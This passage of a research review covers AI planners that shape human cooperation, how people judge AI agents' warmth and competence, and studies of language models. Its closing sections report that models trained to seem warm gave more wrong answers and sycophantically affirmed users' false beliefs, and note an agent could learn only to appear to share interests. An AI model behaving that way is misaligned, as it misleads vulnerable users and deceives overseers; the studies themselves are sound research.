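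The resulting network had a dense core that was 97% cooperators and a periphery that was mostly defectors. Defectors had few neighbours, which limited how many people they could exploit. Nearly all of those neighbours were cooperators, so defectors mostly saw examples of cooperation.

Earlier researchers had argued that cutting links to defectors encourages cooperation by making defection less profitable. Under the trained planner, defectors' average payoff never fell below that of cooperators, yet people still cooperated. McKee and colleagues conclude that short-term payoffs only partly explain people's behavior, and suggest that a preference for fairness and a tendency to conform probably contributed. They did not test these motives directly.

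A neural network's success can be hard to explain, so the researchers tested whether this pattern alone could produce it. They wrote an "encouragement" planner whose recommendations depend only on the two players' latest choices and the round number. For example, it recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In a follow-up with 224 people in 14 groups, the encouragement planner did about as well as the neural network and better than all three alternatives.

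Another possible explanation was that the trained planner's networks simply had more links. Two more follow-ups, with 400 people in 25 groups, tested this. One planner produced about as many links as the trained planner but ignored people's choices, and cooperation fell. Another created as many links as it could, and cooperation fell even faster. This is convincing evidence that it matters which people the planner connects.

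It is less clear how far the result extends. The participants were strangers recruited online, who finished the study in under half an hour on average. The planner made recommendations throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether cooperation would last without it. McKee and colleagues note that it is also an open question whether the approach works in very large networks.

### A planner that allocates resources

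In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a planner with more direct power. Four players depend on a shared pool that starts at its maximum of 200 units. Each round, the planner divides resources from the pool among the players, who keep what they like and return the rest. The returned resources grow by 40% as they go back into the pool.

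Simple allocation rules worked badly. Equal shares encouraged free-riding, and the pool usually collapsed. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, anyone who once returned nothing received nothing more, and so had nothing to return. The trained planner typically withheld resources from defectors for one to five rounds, then made them a more generous offer. With human players, it produced a surplus about 150% greater than the proportional rule did and shared it more equally.

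Both planners limit what defectors can take without permanently excluding them, and in both studies the researchers found a simple rule that worked nearly as well. Koster and colleagues' rule divides a fraction (pool ÷ 200)²² of the pool equally among players and the rest in proportion to what each last returned. The equally divided part is about 10% of a 180-unit pool and about 57% of a 195-unit pool, so defectors get little until the pool is nearly full.

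Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, combined the two settings by training a planner to divide many overlapping pools on a network. Cooperation rose to nearly 100%, compared with about 50% under proportional shares. They reduced the planner's strategy to a simpler rule that protects poorly connected members, rewards contributions from those with a moderate number of links, and redistributes from the best connected. All the players were simulated and changed strategy by a fixed formula, so the result may not apply to people.

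### Who sets the goal, and what refusal protects

McKee and colleagues trained their planner to increase the players' money and make good recommendations. In the network game these goals fit well with cooperation, since each cooperative act costs 0.05 per neighbour and creates 0.10. Goals can conflict in other settings. When Koster and colleagues retrained their planner on more data, it produced a larger but less equally shared surplus than the simple rule did. The players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked but told players with the trained planner only its goal.

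Researchers could instead train a planner to win players' votes. In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review an experiment that did this and warn that majority voting can override legitimate minority views. Votes also leave out the deliberation and representation that democracies rely on. People may behave strategically to influence a planner, even while researchers are collecting its training data. Opaque algorithms that reshape social networks could also have unwanted effects, such as polarised opinions. Tacchetti and colleagues consider such systems not ready for real-world use.

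People can refuse the network planner's recommendations, a safeguard that Koster and colleagues' planner lacks. McKee and colleagues see this as a way to respect human autonomy, and treat each decision to accept or refuse as evidence of what people want from an AI system, as they do with partner choice. But the safeguard covers only the changes that the planner proposes. Players cannot suggest links, opt out of the planner or change its goal. A defector who wants more neighbours has to wait for the planner to recommend a link, which the other person can still refuse.

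McKee and colleagues recognise that refusal is not enough. They suggest letting people opt out entirely, and ask who should direct and fund such systems and how affected communities could steer or resist them. They also propose that a language model could explain the planner's strategy to the group, so that they understand the likely consequences of accepting. The encouragement planner would be much easier to explain and worked about as well, so there is little reason to use the neural network with people once researchers have found the simpler rule.

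## How people judge an agent's warmth and competence

People in the network game could refuse a planner's recommendation, but people can also refuse to deal with an agent at all. McKee has studied what influences that choice with the psychologists Xuechunzi Bai and Susan Fiske. They start from the stereotype content model, a theory Fiske helped develop, which holds that people's impressions of others vary mainly in warmth and competence. Warmth is the impression that another actor is friendly, trustworthy and well-intentioned, and competence is the impression that it can carry out its intentions.

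Perceived warmth depends on the covariation of interests, the degree to which two actors' goals or outcomes rise and fall together, so allies seem warm and rivals seem cold. Perceived competence depends on status, because people tend to assume that those in high positions got there through ability. A high-status rival will therefore seem competent but cold.

### From people to AI systems

McKee and colleagues applied the theory to AI in nine studies with 3,300 participants. They expected a system to seem warm when its reward is aligned with the interests of the person interacting with it. It is less clear what status means for a machine, so they added autonomy as another source of perceived competence. A system that takes the initiative seems more competent than one that acts only on command, which may look like a device.

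In one study, 154 people rated 15 real systems on five-point scales. The averages for the three main types were as follows.

| Type of system | Example | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game competitors | AlphaGo | 2.66 | 3.65 |
| Virtual assistants | Siri | 3.11 | 3.68 |
| Recommender systems | Netflix's film suggestions | 2.70 | 3.27 |

Each extra point of perceived shared interests was associated with 0.42 more points of warmth. Each extra point of autonomy was associated with 0.25 more points of competence, and each extra point of status with 0.11 more. The warmth result is less informative than it looks because the two measures overlap. The only measure of shared interests was whether participants thought the system was "good for society", which is nearly the same as whether they thought it was "well-intentioned", the rating that made up half of the warmth score. It is also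 an imperfect measure of shared interests, since a system can be good for society without being good for the person rating it.

Two experiments then tested cause and effect using short descriptions of an invented system called Rho. In one, with 901 people, some participants read that Rho was rewarded for helping people with their goals, and others that it was rewarded for something else, such as beating its opponents. The first group thought Rho's interests matched their own only slightly more (3.31 against 3.15), and the resulting increase in perceived warmth was just 0.09 points. The other experiment, with 903 people, varied whether Rho could act without a prompt. Perceived autonomy rose from 2.80 to 3.42, which raised perceived competence by about 0.23 points. Both effects are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect of reward alignment is tiny, perhaps because one sentence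 about a system's reward doesn't mean much to people who have nothing at stake.

### Playing for money

The last of the nine studies gave 1,040 people something at stake. Each played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a reinforcement learning agent. At the start of a round both players receive 10 tokens and choose how many to transfer, and the game multiplies transferred tokens by five. A player therefore earns

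10 − own transfer + 5 × the other's transfer

If the participant transfers 4 tokens and the agent transfers 6, the participant earns 10 − 4 + 30 = 36 and the agent earns 10 − 6 + 20 = 24. Each earns 50 if both transfer everything and 10 if both keep everything. Players are tempted to keep everything while the other gives, which can earn them as much as 60. Each token was worth one cent.

The researchers trained three agents with SVO targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, and told participants how their agent's reward related to their own. Some participants had to press a button before the agent would choose, while for others the agent started by itself.

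Participants first rated the agent after making their own transfer but before seeing the agent's. Average warmth was 2.26 for the 0° agent, 2.80 for the 45° agent and 3.08 for the 90° agent, and these differences came from the description alone. The effect was much larger after two rounds, when people had seen how the agent behaved. Agents that started by themselves scored 3.68 for competence, against 3.36 for those that needed a prompt, although the same three agents played in both conditions.

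Participants also gave more to agents they judged warmer. In the first round, each extra point of warmth multiplied the odds of transferring a token by 1.16 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.29), so someone who would otherwise give 5 of the 10 tokens would give about 5.4. In the second round, the odds ratio was 1.39, which would raise the same gift of 5 tokens to about 5.8. Competence made no significant difference in the first round (odds ratio 1.02) and a small one in the second (1.13). By contrast, in another of the nine studies, participants' written impressions of AI contained slightly more about competence than about warmth.

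Random assignment shows that an agent's reward affects how warm it seems, but the link between warmth and transfers is only a correlation. People who had just transferred eight tokens may have called the agent warm to justify their own choice. By the second round, people had also seen the agent's first transfer, which could have changed both their rating and how much they transferred.

### Coins and the choice to leave

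McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used a richer game called Coins. Two players of different colours move around a small room where coins in both colours keep appearing. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players' combined score is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone.

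The researchers made four agents by crossing two settings. One was the agent's SVO, set to 0° (selfish) or 45° (prosocial) using the weighted-sum form that this paper introduced. The other was a "trembling hand", which replaced either half of the agent's moves with random ones or none. The selfish agents learned to grab every coin, and the prosocial ones learned to avoid the other player's coins. As expected, participants found the prosocial agents much warmer than the selfish ones, and the agents without the trembling hand more competent than those with it.

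In the first two studies, each participant played 12 one-minute episodes, rated the agent after each one, and said after every second episode which of the last two agents they preferred. The third study tested partner choice. Participants played one episode with an agent, rated the agent, and then chose whether to play the next episode with it or alone. McKee and colleagues preferred this test because people may tell researchers what they think they want to hear, whereas a choice with money at stake has consequences. They also saw it as a stand-in for the decision to adopt an AI system, and as a way to respect people's autonomy.

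The table shows how well three kinds of information predicted people's preferences. A higher R² means a closer prediction. The third study used a different version of R², so its values can be compared only with each other.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 101 | 99 | 301 |
| What people gave | Stated preference | Stated preference | Partner choice |
| R² from the participant's score | 0.363 | 0.214 | 0.101 |
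| R² from which agents they met | 0.362 | 0.403 | 0.188 |
| R² from warmth and competence | 0.436 | 0.496 | 0.242 |
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | Not significant |

People's impressions of an agent were the best predictor of their preferences every time. In the partner-choice study, a participant with an even chance of staying with the agent would have about a 68% chance if they rated it one point warmer.

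The second and third studies added 2 points to every reward so that nobody could lose points. McKee and colleagues considered the dilemma unchanged, but the addition matters because the number of coins that players collect is not fixed. Taking the other player's coin lowered the pair's total by 1 before the change and raised it by 3 afterward. Two greedy players could therefore do quite well, which may be one reason score predicted preferences so poorly in the second study.

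### Why would people prefer a less competent partner?

McKee and colleagues did not expect competence to lower people's stated preferences. The obvious explanation is that a selfish agent steals more coins when it is skilful. This fits the preferences, since participants liked the selfish agent better when half its moves were random.

If that fully explained the effect, controlling for the participant's score should make it disappear. The effect shrank in the first study but remained in both (odds ratios of 0.85 and 0.80 for a typical difference in competence). But score is an imperfect measure of the harm, because participants saw only their three most recent pickups, never a running total, and a stolen coin may annoy people more than two lost points would suggest. The analysis also assumed that competence has the same effect for every agent. Estimating the effect separately for selfish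 and prosocial agents would be more informative, because people would presumably welcome skill in a prosocial partner.

Warmth remained the strongest predictor after the same adjustment, so warmth ratings don't simply reflect a high score. But people rated the agents after playing with them, so the ratings may partly reflect how that minute of play went, which could differ considerably between two people who met the same agent. To show that warmth itself makes people stay, an experiment would have to change how warm an agent seems while keeping its play the same.

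### Guilt and exploitation

Some Coins players felt guilty about taking advantage of the prosocial agents. One wrote that they stole coins because it was easy and then felt "kind of bad". The selfish agents made some players angry, and one wanted to erase a character from the game.

This seems to conflict with *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which found that people readily exploit cooperative AI. In its Trust game, one player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to a partner, who then either gives both players 70 or takes 100 and leaves the first player nothing. When the first player was human, 75% of partners chose the equal split, compared with only 34% when it was an AI agent. People expected the AI to hand over the decision about as often as they expected a human to (83% and 79%), so distrust does not explain the difference. People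 also cooperated less with AI in the prisoner's dilemma (36% against 49%), but not significantly less in Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner brings no gain. Participants reported guilt after exploiting humans, but not after exploiting AI.

The two findings can be reconciled. The evidence of guilt in Coins comes from a few written comments, and the study had no human partners for comparison, so people may feel some guilt towards an agent but much less than towards a person. Coins players also watched their partner move and lose coins, while Karpus and colleagues had participants make single decisions with a partner they couldn't see. Karpus and colleagues' result is the stronger evidence on how people treat AI compared with humans. It is a problem for prosocial agents, which are easy to exploit even without a human prejudice against them.

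The prejudice may not be universal. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, that participants in the United States again cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, but participants in Japan treated both alike. McKee's studies of warmth and competence included only people living in the United States when their recruitment rules specified a country, so their results may also differ elsewhere.

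### What impressions have to do with alignment

McKee and colleagues argue that impressions matter because AI systems depend on people for instructions, feedback, auditing and oversight. People who avoid a beneficial system miss its benefits and provide none of these. But wariness is also useful, because trying to work out whose interests a system serves gives people some protection against harmful ones. The aim should therefore be to make systems that deserve to seem warm, and McKee and colleagues advise developers to think about the incentives they build in.

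The argument depends on people judging agents correctly. In the prisoner's dilemma they had an honest description of the agent's reward, and in Coins they could see who took whose coins. Even so, they partly misjudged competence, since a button and a line of description made the same agent look less capable. This error could also weaken oversight, because if people mistake independence for skill, developers have a reason to build systems that ask for less direction.

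In the Coins paper, McKee and colleagues write that preferences do not solve the problem of value alignment. They suggest that developers might train agents to be preferred, but warn that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). An agent trained to win partner choices could learn to share its partner's interests, or only to appear to share them.

### Warm language without shared interests

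The agents in Coins could not talk, so they could seem warm only by leaving coins alone, whereas a language model can seem warm through what it says. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, including McKee, 2025) measured how often models behave in ways that encourage people to see them as human. It covered 14 such behaviours, including expressions of empathy, claims to have feelings and references to a body. Another language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024, and three models acted as judges.

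All four models had similar profiles. Relationship-building, such as empathy and validation of what the user said, was the most common kind of behaviour, especially in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, so a single-question test would miss much of this behaviour.

The researchers then had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro prompted to show either many or few of these behaviours. People rated the version that showed many at 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other at 3.25. The model's wording alone can therefore change how human-like it seems. The study did not ask whether people trusted the model more or followed its advice, and a higher rating for human-likeness does not necessarily mean that people found the model warmer.

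Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested warmth directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Following the stereotype content model, they defined a language model as warm if its output leads users to infer good intentions. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to be warmer while keeping the content the same, trained five language models on the rewritten replies, and confirmed that people found the new models warmer.

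The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions and on tests of false beliefs rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Three models trained on "cold" rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, so the training alone did not cause the errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

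As Goodhart's law predicts, training made the models seem better intentioned but less useful to the people they were talking to, especially those who were sad or mistaken. Partner choice would be a poor safeguard here, because someone who gets a kind but wrong answer about a medicine may happily come back, whereas a Coins player notices a stolen coin within seconds.

Warmth may not have to reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues got smaller and less consistent effects when they asked for warmth in a prompt, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) ask whether warmth has to reduce safety. They found that warmth training makes models easier to talk into harmful output, although the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues had refused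 harmful requests about as often as the originals. To find out whether warmth itself or the choice of training conversations is responsible, Cheung and Yang wrote conversations in which disagreeable users receive warm, calming replies that don't give in to them.
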